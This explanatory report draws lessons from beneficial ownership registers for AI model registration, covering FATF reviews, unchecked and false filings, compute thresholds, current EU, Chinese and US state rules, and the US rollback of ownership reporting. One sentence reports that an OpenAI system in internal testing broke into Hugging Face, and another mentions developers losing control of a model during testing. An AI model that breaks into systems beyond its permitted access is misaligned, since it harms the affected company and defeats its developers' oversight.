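# Lessons from Beneficial Ownership Registers for AI Model Registration

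## What ownership registers and AI model registration are

A beneficial ownership register is an official record of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Governments keep these records because a company's papers often name only another company, or a person acting for someone else, so an investigator cannot tell from them who profits from a bank account or a building. In 2016 the United Kingdom became the first country to open a public register. Many others have since built registers, some open to everyone and some only to the authorities. Many have disappointed because registrars accepted filings without checking them, shell companies (companies with no real business) hid the owners, and some kinds of company never had to file.

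AI model registration, a newer idea, is a legal duty to file information about an AI model or its developer with a public authority. Researchers proposed national registers of the largest models in 2023, and by late 2026 the European Union, China, California and New York had each passed rules that partly serve this purpose. Both kinds of register start with a private party reporting something officials cannot easily see. Ownership registers have a decade of results to examine and model registers have almost none, so it makes sense to study the older system for mistakes to avoid, while keeping in mind the differences between a company and a model.

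### Legal and beneficial ownership

The legal owner of an asset is the person or company whose name is on the title. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately controls or profits from it. According to the World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011), the distinction comes from British trust law, under which a trustee holds property in his own name but must use it for the benefit of others.

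Companies can put several steps between the legal owner and the beneficial owner. Suppose company A owns an office block, company B holds all the shares in company A, and Maria holds all the shares in company B. Company B is the legal owner of company A, and Maria is its beneficial owner. If Maria's lawyer holds the shares in company B in his own name and follows her instructions, the records name him as the shareholder. He is a nominee, a person who appears as owner or director but acts for someone else, and Maria is still the beneficial owner.

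Most countries take their definition of a beneficial owner from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and reviews countries against them. In FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), a beneficial owner is always a natural person, not a company. A country may use a shareholding threshold to decide who counts, but may not set it above 25 percent. At a threshold of 20 percent, five people with equal shares all count as beneficial owners, but if there are six, none of them meets the threshold. FATF therefore adds a second test, control by other means, such as shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior managers, or a loan agreement that lets the lender direct the company. If nobody meets either test, the record should show the senior manager, marked as such.

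### Why states built registers

A company can own property, hold a bank account and sign contracts in its own name, which makes it a convenient way to hide its real owner. *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study, reviewed more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption and found that most involved at least one company, trust or similar vehicle that concealed the beneficial owner.

FATF adopted the first international standard on beneficial ownership in 2003 and tightened it in 2012. For most of that period, a country could have its company registry collect owners' names, require each company to keep them on file and provide them on request, or rely on existing information such as banks' customer files. Keatinge and Moiseienko explain these options in *For Whose Benefit?*, a paper based on 43 interviews with officials, lawyers, company-formation agents and others. The European Union went further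 with a 2015 directive that required member states to build registers. A 2018 directive opened the registers to the general public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022.

Journalists created much of the pressure for reform. The Panama Papers of 2016 and the Pandora Papers of October 2021, two leaks of files from firms that set up offshore companies, linked politicians and business people to companies whose papers did not name them. In March 2022 FATF revised Recommendation 24, its standard on companies. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) cited the "widely publicised failures" to prevent misuse and FATF's own country reviews, which had found the existing rules largely ineffective. Countries must now place beneficial ownership information with a public authority that acts as a register, or use an alternative mechanism that also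 gives officials efficient access. Companies must hold the information too. FATF also now ties accuracy to verification, so an unchecked declaration is no longer enough under the written standard.

Transparency International's *Progress* called the revision a major step against dirty money. Open Ownership, in *FATF recommendation 24*, welcomed it too but regretted that it did not clearly require countries to have a register. Open Ownership also doubted that a country could give its procurement officials the access FATF now demands without first gathering the data in one place.

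### The path of a filing

The UK government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025) gives the example of a brother and sister who own a company in equal halves. Each holds more than 25 percent of the shares and votes, so each is a beneficial owner, or "person with significant control" in British law. An officer of the company has to identify them, confirm their details with them, and send the information to Companies House, the national registrar, within 14 days. The filing gives each sibling's name, date of birth, nationality, country of residence and addresses, the date control began, and the size of the holding in one of three bands: up to half, between half and three quarters, or three quarters and above.

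The entry may never be blank, so if the officer cannot find out who the owner is, the company must file a notice explaining why. The company has 14 days to report any change, and if it has updated nothing for a year, it must confirm that the entry is still correct. FATF suggests a month as a reasonable period for updates, so the British deadline is fairly strict. Anyone can read the entry, although people at serious risk of violence or intimidation can ask Companies House to protect their details. It is a crime for a person to withhold information from the company, or for a company to file inaccurate information, without a reasonable excuse.

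Companies House was late to introduce identity checks. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* (2025) announced that directors and beneficial owners would have to prove their identity, starting on 18 November 2025 and phased in over twelve months. The registrar can also now question what a company has filed. *Understanding ECCTA compulsory identity verification for PSCs*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes letters that ask a company for evidence of who its beneficial owner is; failure to answer within 14 days is an offence. A passport check can establish that the sister exists and is who she claims to be, but establishing that she owns half the company requires evidence about the company.

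Some other countries allow only licensed intermediaries, such as notaries or company-formation agents, to create a company, which puts a professional between the owner and the registrar. A tax office or a financial intelligence unit may hold the register, and a country may ask banks to file discrepancy reports when a register entry conflicts with what they know about a customer.

### Two proposals for a model register

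The case for registering AI models explicitly borrowed from company law at the outset. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that companies must register so that people dealing with them can trust they are not fronts for crime. Firms that handle nuclear material or dangerous pathogens also register. Governments, by contrast, knew only what AI companies chose to disclose about their large models.

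They proposed a national register for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would be legally required to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The filings would be confidential to protect trade secrets, and developers would not have to hand over the model itself or its data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers could ask a supplier for proof of registration. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, with removal from the register as the minimum. The proposal included no safety standards or licences and was meant as a first step that would let officials learn about the models.

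They also claimed that registration would bring a quicker benefit by separating scrupulous developers from those with something to hide, who would try to evade it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a missing entry reveals an evader only if somebody outside the register knows that the model exists. Hidden owners have also seldom avoided registering their companies, which file like any other but give a nominee's name.

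McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a detailed design in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. A registry needs a rule for which models must register, and the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold that recurs in law is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it, running continuously. McKernon and colleagues favoured such proxies because more compute tends to yield a more capable model, and because tests of dangerous capabilities were still too immature to decide which models should register.

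Under their proposal a model qualifies if it passes any one of several thresholds:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens (word fragments) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or has shown that it makes work in such a field easier.

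They chose the numbers to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. They also expected to revise the numbers, since better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

The filing would cover the developer's legal name, registration number and contacts; the model's size, compute, training data and general architecture; the hardware and the security measures around it; the results of any tests the developer had run; and how the developer monitors the model after release. Ownership structure, parent companies and foreign shareholdings appear only among the optional items, which the authors thought might be "less vital or practical to share". A government that adopted only the core list might therefore not know who controls the developer.

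McKernon and colleagues recommended that developers register models before public deployment, and called earlier oversight a long-term goal. Earlier registration has precedents, since US drug makers register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues also accepted that a model could do harm before release, for instance if someone stole it or its developers lost control of it during testing. But a developer early in training cannot yet report what the model can do, and many models are never released. After registering, developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The US Commerce Department was then proposing quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would add work without adding much safety information. They thought yearly updates would be too infrequent because the field was moving so fast.

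The hardest drafting problem was defining a new model. A derivative model is made from another by fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), merging, compression or distillation (training a model on another's outputs). Derivatives multiply quickly. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the label covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family under its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, such as 20 percent, in size, compute or training data. If a family's largest member took 10^26 operations to train, a new version would need a full filing at 1.2 × 10^26, and below that the developer would report only its name. To stop developers from putting all their models in one family, every member would have the same obligations as the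 strongest, and a model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

Under the proposal, enforcement would rely chiefly on customers. Businesses would have to check a public index before using a qualifying model, much as US pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Fines set as a share of the developer's turnover would back this up.

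### What exists in late 2026

No government has adopted either proposal in full, though the European Union has come closest on AI models. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that meets the Act's test for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. The notification must include the information that shows this. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models, with allowance for trade secrets, and can also act on models it has not been notified about. These duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping before release.

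Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The AI Act also provides for a separate register of high-risk systems, such as those in law enforcement or education, which McKernon and colleagues described as little more than a contact directory.

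China's filing system is older and serves a different purpose. It began with rules issued in 2021, which the government extended in 2022 and 2023. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, providers must file if their algorithms generate synthetic content or can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten days of publication, they submit their name, the field of application and a self-assessment. The system aims to manage public opinion and prevent social disruption, so the threshold depends on influence over the public, not on training compute.

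California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both require a developer to publish a report when it releases such a model. Under the RAISE Act, the report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The act does not require the report to give the model's training compute or name any earlier model from which it derives. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

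Of the two, only New York requires a filing that resembles an entry in a company register. The largest developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office and renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and contacts and, for privately held firms, its larger beneficial owners. It registers developers and does not require them to list their models. Illinois has its own AI safety act, which can apply to companies that develop AI as well as those that deploy it, according to 虎嗅网.

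In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models with dangerous dual-use abilities, they also had to report on security, who owned the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When New York finalised its act in spring 2026, the Trump administration was pressing for a single federal law to replace separate state laws, but Congress had not passed one.

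### The two systems side by side

| | Ownership register | Model register |
|---|---|---|
| Thing registered | A company and the people behind it | A model, its developer, or both |
| Who files | An officer of the company | The developer or provider |
| Fact that may stay hidden | Which human being owns or controls the company | That a model exists, how much compute it took, what it can do, or which model it derives from |
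| Motive to hide it | To launder money, take bribes, or evade tax or sanctions | To avoid paperwork and further regulation, guard trade secrets, or get round export controls |

Ownership registers and AI model registration are most alike in their mechanics. Both use a numerical threshold, 25 percent of the shares for ownership and 10^26 operations for models, which gives some filers a reason to stay just under it. Both require tracing a chain, either through a series of companies to a person or from a derivative model back to its source. Entries in both go out of date unless filers update them.

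Ownership registers have far more filers than AI model registers. Companies House expected six to seven million people to prove their identity in the first year of checks, according to PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout*. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues counted only "a handful" of laboratories able to build a frontier model, and the EU's letters of August 2026 went to a few dozen providers. FATF advises countries to automate checks where they can and to save closer scrutiny for risky companies. A registrar with thirty filers does not need to be so selective, because an official can read every filing and telephone the person who signed it. That would quickly become harder if a register tried to list every derivative model.

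A company also exists in law because a registry entered it, and the state can end it by striking out the entry. A model is a file of numbers that works whether or not it is registered, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. De-registration could hurt a developer that sells access through its own servers, since business customers would have to stop buying. Once a developer has released the weights for download, however, nobody can cut off access from a single point, and removing the model from a register would not stop the copies from running.

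The comparison is weakest on motive. People who hide behind shell companies want nobody to connect them with the business, but frontier developers advertise and sell under their own names. Officials would learn little that wasn't already public from a register that recorded only who these developers are. A well-known developer may still prefer to keep an unreleased model quiet. The OpenAI system that broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was in internal testing, with no release planned, according to 虎嗅网. The people behind a famous brand can also be obscure, particularly in a privately held firm, and there the lessons of ownership registers apply almost unchanged.

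Ownership is also recorded in more places than training is. A registrar can compare a beneficial owner's name with passport records, tax files and land registries that other officials compiled for other reasons. A figure for training compute comes from the developer's own logs, and the only other party likely to have a record of it is the compute provider that rented out the chips, if the developer did not own them.

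## What happens when filings are taken on trust

Companies House accepted ownership filings for more than nine years before it began to check the identity of the people they named. *In the Dark* (Szakonyi and Martini, 2021), a study of Luxembourg's investment funds for Transparency International, observed that registrars around the world rarely had a mandate to verify what companies told them. There is now a good deal of evidence about the effects of this trust, from FATF's peer reviews, which judge whether a country's whole system works, and from journalists, campaigners and academics who have gone through the entries. These findings matter for a model register because its central figure, training compute, would also come from the filer.

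### How FATF scores a country

Experts from several governments carry out a FATF review, though the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank sometimes leads it. The team studies the country's laws, visits for a couple of weeks or more, and publishes a report with two sets of scores.

Technical compliance measures whether a country has the required laws, regulations and institutions. The country receives a rating for each of the 40 FATF Recommendations, which can be compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor ones), partially compliant (moderate ones) or non-compliant (major ones). Effectiveness measures whether the system works. The country receives a rating of high, substantial, moderate or low for each of 11 results it should achieve.

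The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses both a country's ownership rules and their results. Recommendation 24 covers companies, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements. The intended result, Immediate Outcome 5, is that criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts and that officials can find out who owns them without obstacles. FATF treats a country's laws as adequate if it rates them compliant or largely compliant, and treats the country as effective if it earns a high or substantial rating. Even a substantial rating leaves "moderate improvements" to make. The country has to show the reviewers that its measures work.

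### The 2022 stocktaking

FATF (2022) summarized its fourth round of reviews, which had by then covered 120 of 205 jurisdictions. It reported that 52 percent had adequate ownership laws and that 9 percent, or about eleven countries, were effective. FATF describes the 52 percent as an average for companies and trusts, but its chart shows 52 percent for one of the two Recommendations and 45 percent for the other, so the figure can only be taken to mean about half.

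Countries did worse on ownership than on most of what FATF measures. Averaged across all 40 Recommendations, 76 percent of countries had adequate laws, and averaged across all 11 outcomes, 21 percent were effective. Even among FATF's own members, which account for about 85 percent of the world's economic output, only 16 percent were effective on ownership, compared with 7 percent of the countries that belong only to its affiliated regional bodies.

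Part of the gap between laws and results comes from how FATF compiled the figures. Where it could, it updated the law scores to reflect reforms made after a review, but it took the effectiveness scores from the original reviews, which go back to 2013. A country that passed an ownership law after its review and then enforced it well would count as adequate on law and ineffective in practice. FATF does not estimate how many countries fit that description.

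FATF also read 59 of the reports closely. Every country in that group with an effective rating on ownership used more than one source of information, such as a register combined with banks' customer files. But only about six countries were rated effective, which is too few to prove that a country needs several sources. Of the roughly forty countries that used several sources, 84 percent still scored low or moderate. This is fairly good evidence that using several sources is not enough.

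### The current round

FATF and its regional bodies have been publishing a new round of reviews since December 2025. The table combines FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026), last updated in May, with the scores published on FATF's *Canada* page in September.

| Country | Report | Company ownership law (Recommendation 24) | Ownership result (Immediate Outcome 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | December 2025 | Partially compliant | Moderate |
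| Malaysia | December 2025 | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Serbia | December 2025 | Largely compliant | Substantial |
| Latvia | February 2026 | Largely compliant | High |
| Austria | April 2026 | Largely compliant | High |
| Italy | April 2026 | Partially compliant | Moderate |
| Singapore | May 2026 | Partially compliant | Moderate |
| Canada | September 2026 | Partially compliant | Moderate |

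Three of the eight are effective, a much higher rate than 9 percent, but these eight were just the first countries to be assessed. The law scores are not comparable with those of 2022 either, since FATF now judges laws against its updated standards. Countries with better laws tended to get better results. No country with partially compliant laws got more than a moderate result, and only Malaysia had largely compliant laws without an effective system. In Singapore the problem was specific to ownership, the only one of the first six outcomes that its reviewers did not rate substantial.

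The ratings are also out of date by the time they appear. According to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia*, the reviewers visited Latvia in November 2024, fifteen months before their report came out.

FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) attributes the Austrian result to the use of several sources, with the register at the centre, and to banks and other firms that consult it. The Austrian registrar also checks filings in a way that most do not. According to OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2025), its system picks entries for review every month, some at random and some by risk, and scores each filing on how likely it is to be wrong. Staff then follow up on the findings.

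The same OECD report gives separate evidence of the gap between law and practice in its follow-up to Global Forum reviews. The Global Forum checks how well countries share tax information with one another. Reviewers had made 57 recommendations about beneficial ownership to the first 25 countries examined in 2025. Countries had dealt with 11 of them, mostly by changing laws. Another 37 were still in progress, mostly on putting laws into practice, and 9 had seen no real action. Where countries had fixed their legal frameworks, reviewers issued seven new recommendations on putting the changes into practice, all concerning ownership information. This supports FATF's broader finding, and the way scores are compiled cannot explain the lag here.

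### Honest mistakes

Peer reviewers do not examine individual entries, so they cannot tell whether a register is wrong because of honest mistakes, missing filings or deliberate falsehoods, each of which needs a different response. Most of the evidence comes from Britain and Luxembourg. In Britain, Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates corruption, worked with volunteer data scientists to analyse more than 10 million Companies House records as they stood on 1 March 2018. They searched for odd patterns and compared the entries with lists of politicians and disqualified directors. In Luxembourg, users could search the register only by company name, so the newspaper *Le Monde* copied the site and shared 3.3 million documents on more than 140,000 companies with OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists. The resulting stories appeared in February 2021 under the name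 OpenLux.

Some filing errors are obvious. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register* reports that 2,160 British beneficial owners had given 2016 as their year of birth, and that others gave years as late as 9988. The form had accepted any date. Companies House then made a simple fix, adding a prompt for owners who seem to be under 16 or over 100.

Other errors look just like fraud. In 2017 a company part-owned by Jeremy Hunt, then the UK's health secretary, stated in a filing that it had no beneficial owner, although Hunt and his wife each held more than 25 percent. Hunt's spokesman blamed the accountant and called it a genuine oversight. A registrar could not have told from the filing whether it was a mistake or a lie. Global Witness found 328 companies that appeared to control themselves through a loop of other companies, which British company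 law forbids, and treated the loops as a possible way to hide owners. The academic study *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) found 282 cases in which a company was listed as its own owner, which were deleted during data cleaning.

Most problems that checks find in filings are probably honest mistakes. *Beneficial Ownership Taking the Extra Step to Data Accuracy* (2023), from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, notes that most discrepancies firms report to registrars are benign.

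### Missing filings

Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5 percent of active companies in 2018. That figure mainly counted companies that had filed nothing, and Global Witness thought the true rate was far higher. Of the companies that had to file, 87 percent had named at least one beneficial owner. Another 335,010 had declared that they had none. The rules allow this if nobody passes the 25 percent threshold, but companies did not have to offer evidence and Companies House did not question their declarations. Companies that had made this declaration ultimately controlled a further 46,042 companies.

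Compliance varied with the kind of firm. Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several large money-laundering scandals, came under the rules in June 2017. Eight months later, 35 percent of them reported that they had not finished identifying their owners, compared with 1 percent of ordinary companies six months after the register opened.

OCCRP's *Shedding Light on Big Secrets in Tiny Luxembourg* (2021) reports that *Le Monde* calculated that only 52 percent of companies in Luxembourg had declared a real owner a year after the register opened, while the authorities put the figure near 88 percent. Much of the difference may come from what counts as compliance. About 40,000 of the roughly 68,000 companies without a declared owner had nobody above the threshold and so had nothing to declare. Counting them as compliant raises the rate to roughly 80 percent. The authorities accepted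 that 26,000 others were breaking the law, and they were passing those companies' names to prosecutors.

A company that persistently fails to file still exists in law and can hold assets abroad, and some countries have no legal way to dissolve it. Some countries class such companies as inactive. Reviewers had made 13 recommendations about inactive companies across the 25 countries in the OECD report, and none had been dealt with.

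### False entries

Some falsehoods show up only in patterns across a whole register. Thirty-one people each controlled more than 100 British companies, over 9,000 in all, which suggests that some were nominees. Another 10,150 companies named as their controller a foreign company from a country with no approved stock exchange, though the rules allow a foreign company to be named only if it is listed on such an exchange. Nearly three quarters had links to secrecy jurisdictions. Global Witness also looked at addresses shared by more than 100 companies. On average, 3 percent of the companies at such an address declared that they had no owner, but at one business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 companies did. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 of those companies.

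A suspicious pattern is only a reason to investigate. One of the 31 people ran a firm that sets up companies for customers, and most of his 997 companies were dormant, probably waiting for a buyer. Global Witness combined its warning signs into a score and found 2,682 companies with three or more, but stressed that no sign proves wrongdoing and that nobody could measure non-compliance exactly. Its later count, made after the problems had become public, was not very different. It found 336,224 companies declaring no owner, 487 in ownership loops, and a number of companies at one London address apparently controlled by children under two.

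*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) lists the usual ways to verify ownership data: compulsory fields, sworn declarations, checks by professionals and discrepancy reports from banks. Jofre and Knobel consider these effective at finding inconsistencies within one company's record. However, they can miss a nominee who fronts for two hundred companies if each company's record is consistent.

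Comparing a register with another official record can reveal missing declarations. Szakonyi and Martini identified 16,777 investment funds in the Luxembourg data and found that 81 percent had declared no beneficial owner. This did not prove a breach, because many funds have no investor above 25 percent, so they matched 719 of the funds with reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which asks for the approximate number of beneficial owners but not their names. If a fund has three owners or fewer, at least one must hold a third or more, so Luxembourg law should require a name. Of the 112 such funds they found, only 17 had named anyone in Luxembourg.

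Luxembourg's financial regulator replied that the two registers define ownership differently and cannot be compared. The objection has some merit, because if a fund's US filing lists three owners and one is a pension scheme, there may be no individual who owns a quarter of the fund. But it doesn't explain two cases in which the Luxembourg entry looked complete. One fund listed a British lawyer at its management firm as owning 100 percent of its shares, while its US filing listed three owners. Another listed a lawyer at its manager as owning 98 percent, although an Illinois public pension fund had invested 100 million euros. Both entries would have passed any check that used only the Luxembourg register.

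The methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Honest mistakes | Missing filings | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on dates, countries and blank fields | Impossible values | Gaps within a filing | Only careless ones |
| Matching entries against the list of all companies | None | Companies that filed nothing | None |
| Searching for patterns across the register | Some, such as self-ownership | Clusters of "no owner" statements | Loops and mass nominees |
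| Comparing with another official record | Most, if definitions match | Those of companies in both records | Those where the filer gave two accounts |
| Random sample, with evidence from the company | Most | Most | Those that the evidence contradicts |

Even an unchecked register seems to change behaviour. Registrations of new Scottish limited partnerships in the last quarter of 2017 were 80 percent below their peak at the end of 2015, and Global Witness credits the ownership rules for the fall. Two years of bad publicity may also explain part of it. In Luxembourg, 2020 was the first year on record in which more companies closed than opened, but neither this figure nor the Scottish one shows where the business went.

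### Lies that look plausible

None of the pattern searches would flag a living adult with a real address who is listed as the owner of one company. A case in the Global Witness study shows how little such an entry proves. The Ukrainian lender PrivatBank was suing its former owners in London, alleging that they had taken $1.7 billion through loans to shell companies, which they denied. The bank said three British companies had received most of the money. In 2017 all three declared that they had reason to believe they had no beneficial owner. In early 2018 two of them named a man as their owner. This improved both entries on every statistical measure, but the register still could not show whether he was the real owner.

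Counting how many companies have named an owner has the same weakness, because a company that replaces a blank with a nominee raises the total. Luxembourg's register listed three Saudis close to the crown prince as the owners of a company that holds a $300 million estate outside Paris, although press reports had named the crown prince himself as its ultimate beneficiary. OCCRP's journalists noticed the difference because the story was already public. If the house and its owner had been obscure, they would have had nothing to compare the filing with.

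A reader could check a plausible entry by tracing the chain of shareholdings up from the company. But Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, points out that many registers record only the next company in the chain, so the later links needed to verify the declared owner are missing.

The British and Luxembourg studies also started from suspicious entries, so they cannot show what share of all entries is false. Estimating that share requires a random sample and proof of ownership from each company in it. If a registrar checked 400 random entries this way and found 20 to be false, it could estimate that about 5 percent of all entries are false, with a margin of roughly two points either way. The estimate would still be a minimum, because a nominee with good paperwork would pass the check. Open Ownership's director told OCCRP that Denmark checks samples in this way. Austria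 includes random picks in its monthly reviews.

FATF's reviewers assess how a country looks for false filings and what it does when it finds them. A high rating means that it does both well, but reviewers cannot count the false filings that go undetected.

### When the filer reports its own figures

Model registers are so new that auditors have had little to examine. The closest available test is California's register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Brokers must report how many privacy requests they received, a figure that, like training compute, comes from the filer's own systems.

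*Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) compared the figures brokers had posted on their own websites for 2025 with those in the state register in April 2026. It found 494 mismatches. The register had the higher figure in 271 cases and the lower in 223, which looks more like disorder than a common effort to under-report. Tapad reported more than 29 million requests on its site but 2,537 in the register. T-Mobile USA reported over 16 million on its site and 1.6 million in the register, and AtData 1.4 million and 136,000. The last two pairs differ by a factor of about ten, so a misplaced digit may be the cause. The comparison required no access to brokers' internal systems, but it cannot show which figure is right, and it would miss an error if both figures came from the same faulty log.

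A registrar could run a similar check on a model filing that listed both the hardware and the training compute, as McKernon and colleagues proposed. Suppose a developer reports using 6 × 10^25 operations, below the usual threshold of 10^26, on 20,000 chips that ran for 90 days and could each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Chips do not run at full speed for months, though, and the filing would be accurate if these had averaged 39 percent of full speed. The registrar could use this arithmetic to catch a misplaced digit and decide which filings to question. To confirm the reported figure, it would need records of how heavily the chips were used, preferably from someone other than the developer. The transparency report that New York requires at a model's release need not state training compute, so even this rough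 check is impossible there.

Outsiders could spot contradictions in ownership filings only if they could see the filings. Global Witness needed bulk data, and the OpenLux reporters had to copy a website to get it. If model filings were confidential, as Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed, only officials could spot contradictions.

Missing filings would be harder to measure for models than for companies. Global Witness could calculate that 87 percent of companies had named an owner because Companies House already held a list of every company, but no such list of models exists. A registrar could compare its entries with the models on public sale, but that would not reveal an unregistered model that a developer keeps for its own use.

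## Which developers and models must register

Much of a register's value depends on which companies the law covers, because a registrar can question a doubtful filing but receives nothing from companies that don't have to file. The clearest case is the United States, where the number of companies required to report fell from about 32 million to about 20,000 in March 2025, although Congress had not amended the law. The laws on frontier AI models also rely on definitions and thresholds, so it matters who can change them and how.

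### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, required most corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The requirement applied to companies formed in a US state and to foreign companies registered to do business in one. FinCEN's detailed rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Only law enforcement and a few other users could see the entries.

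The act exempted 23 categories of company, according to Open Ownership's *Coverage of corporate vehicles in beneficial ownership disclosure regimes*. Many covered businesses such as banks, whose owners were presumably already known to regulators. Another covered large operating companies, meaning those with more than 20 employees, a physical office and turnover above $5 million. Shell companies tend to have few employees, as Fortune (2022) explained, so the act deliberately targeted small firms. Open Ownership doubted that large firms could safely be exempted. Prosecutors in other countries have brought money-laundering cases involving large companies, and where governments made similar exemptions, abuse moved to the exempt kinds of company.

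The act also let the Treasury Secretary exempt any other "entity or class of entities" after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security also had to agree in writing.

### The rollback

Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide, and a second Texas judge issued a similar order in January. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January 2025, and the second judge suspended his own on 18 February. The government could then enforce the act against everyone except the plaintiffs in an earlier Alabama case. It set a new deadline of 21 March, but on 2 March the Treasury announced it would not enforce the act against US citizens or US companies.

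The exemption followed on 26 March, in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). This interim rule took effect immediately, before the public could comment. It removed every company formed in the United States from the register. Foreign companies registered in a US state still had to report, but only owners who were not US persons (broadly, citizens and residents), so a foreign company owned entirely by US persons had no owners to report.

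The government's main argument was cost. FinCEN had estimated that initial filings would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, and it expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year on average. It also argued that most of the exempted companies were small, that the vast majority were honest, and that banks would still have to ask corporate customers for their owners when opening an account. It considered foreign companies a greater risk to national security.

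In 2022 Treasury officials estimated the cost at about $85 per business. At that price, 32 million companies would have spent $2.7 billion, so most of the $21.7 billion cost figure must have come from companies with more complicated ownership. FinCEN estimated that a single initial report would cost from $82 for a simple structure to almost $2,600 for a complex one. Simple businesses such as corner shops therefore accounted for little of the total, and a short form for them would have answered the complaint about small businesses better than an exemption that also covered complicated companies.

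FinCEN acknowledged that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the information lost by exempting American companies. It also acknowledged that the Treasury's 2022 risk assessment had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. Bank checks fill only part of the gap, since a company can own a building without opening a bank account. As evidence that foreign companies were riskier, FinCEN cited a FATF report in which most shell company cases involved a company in a foreign jurisdiction. But a Delaware company is foreign to an investigator in Paris, so that finding does little to show that exempting American companies is safe.

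### Courts, deletion and a new lawsuit

In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit overturned an Alabama judge's ruling against the Corporate Transparency Act, as Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025) reported in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*. The court held that Congress could pass the act under its power over commerce, and that the reporting duty was not an unreasonable search. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear this case and another challenge, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, but by then the act applied to hardly anyone.

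On 11 August 2026 the Treasury made the exemptions permanent. Its announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the change "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". FinCEN also announced that it would delete information that US persons had already filed, identifying them by clues such as a US passport or driver's licence. According to Bisanz and colleagues, it plans to go through the database only once and will not delete information filed after 10 February 2027. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, had welcomed the promise of deletion in *Major Win for Main Street* (2025), which called the reporting rule unconstitutional and invasive. The appeals court rejected the constitutional argument three months later.

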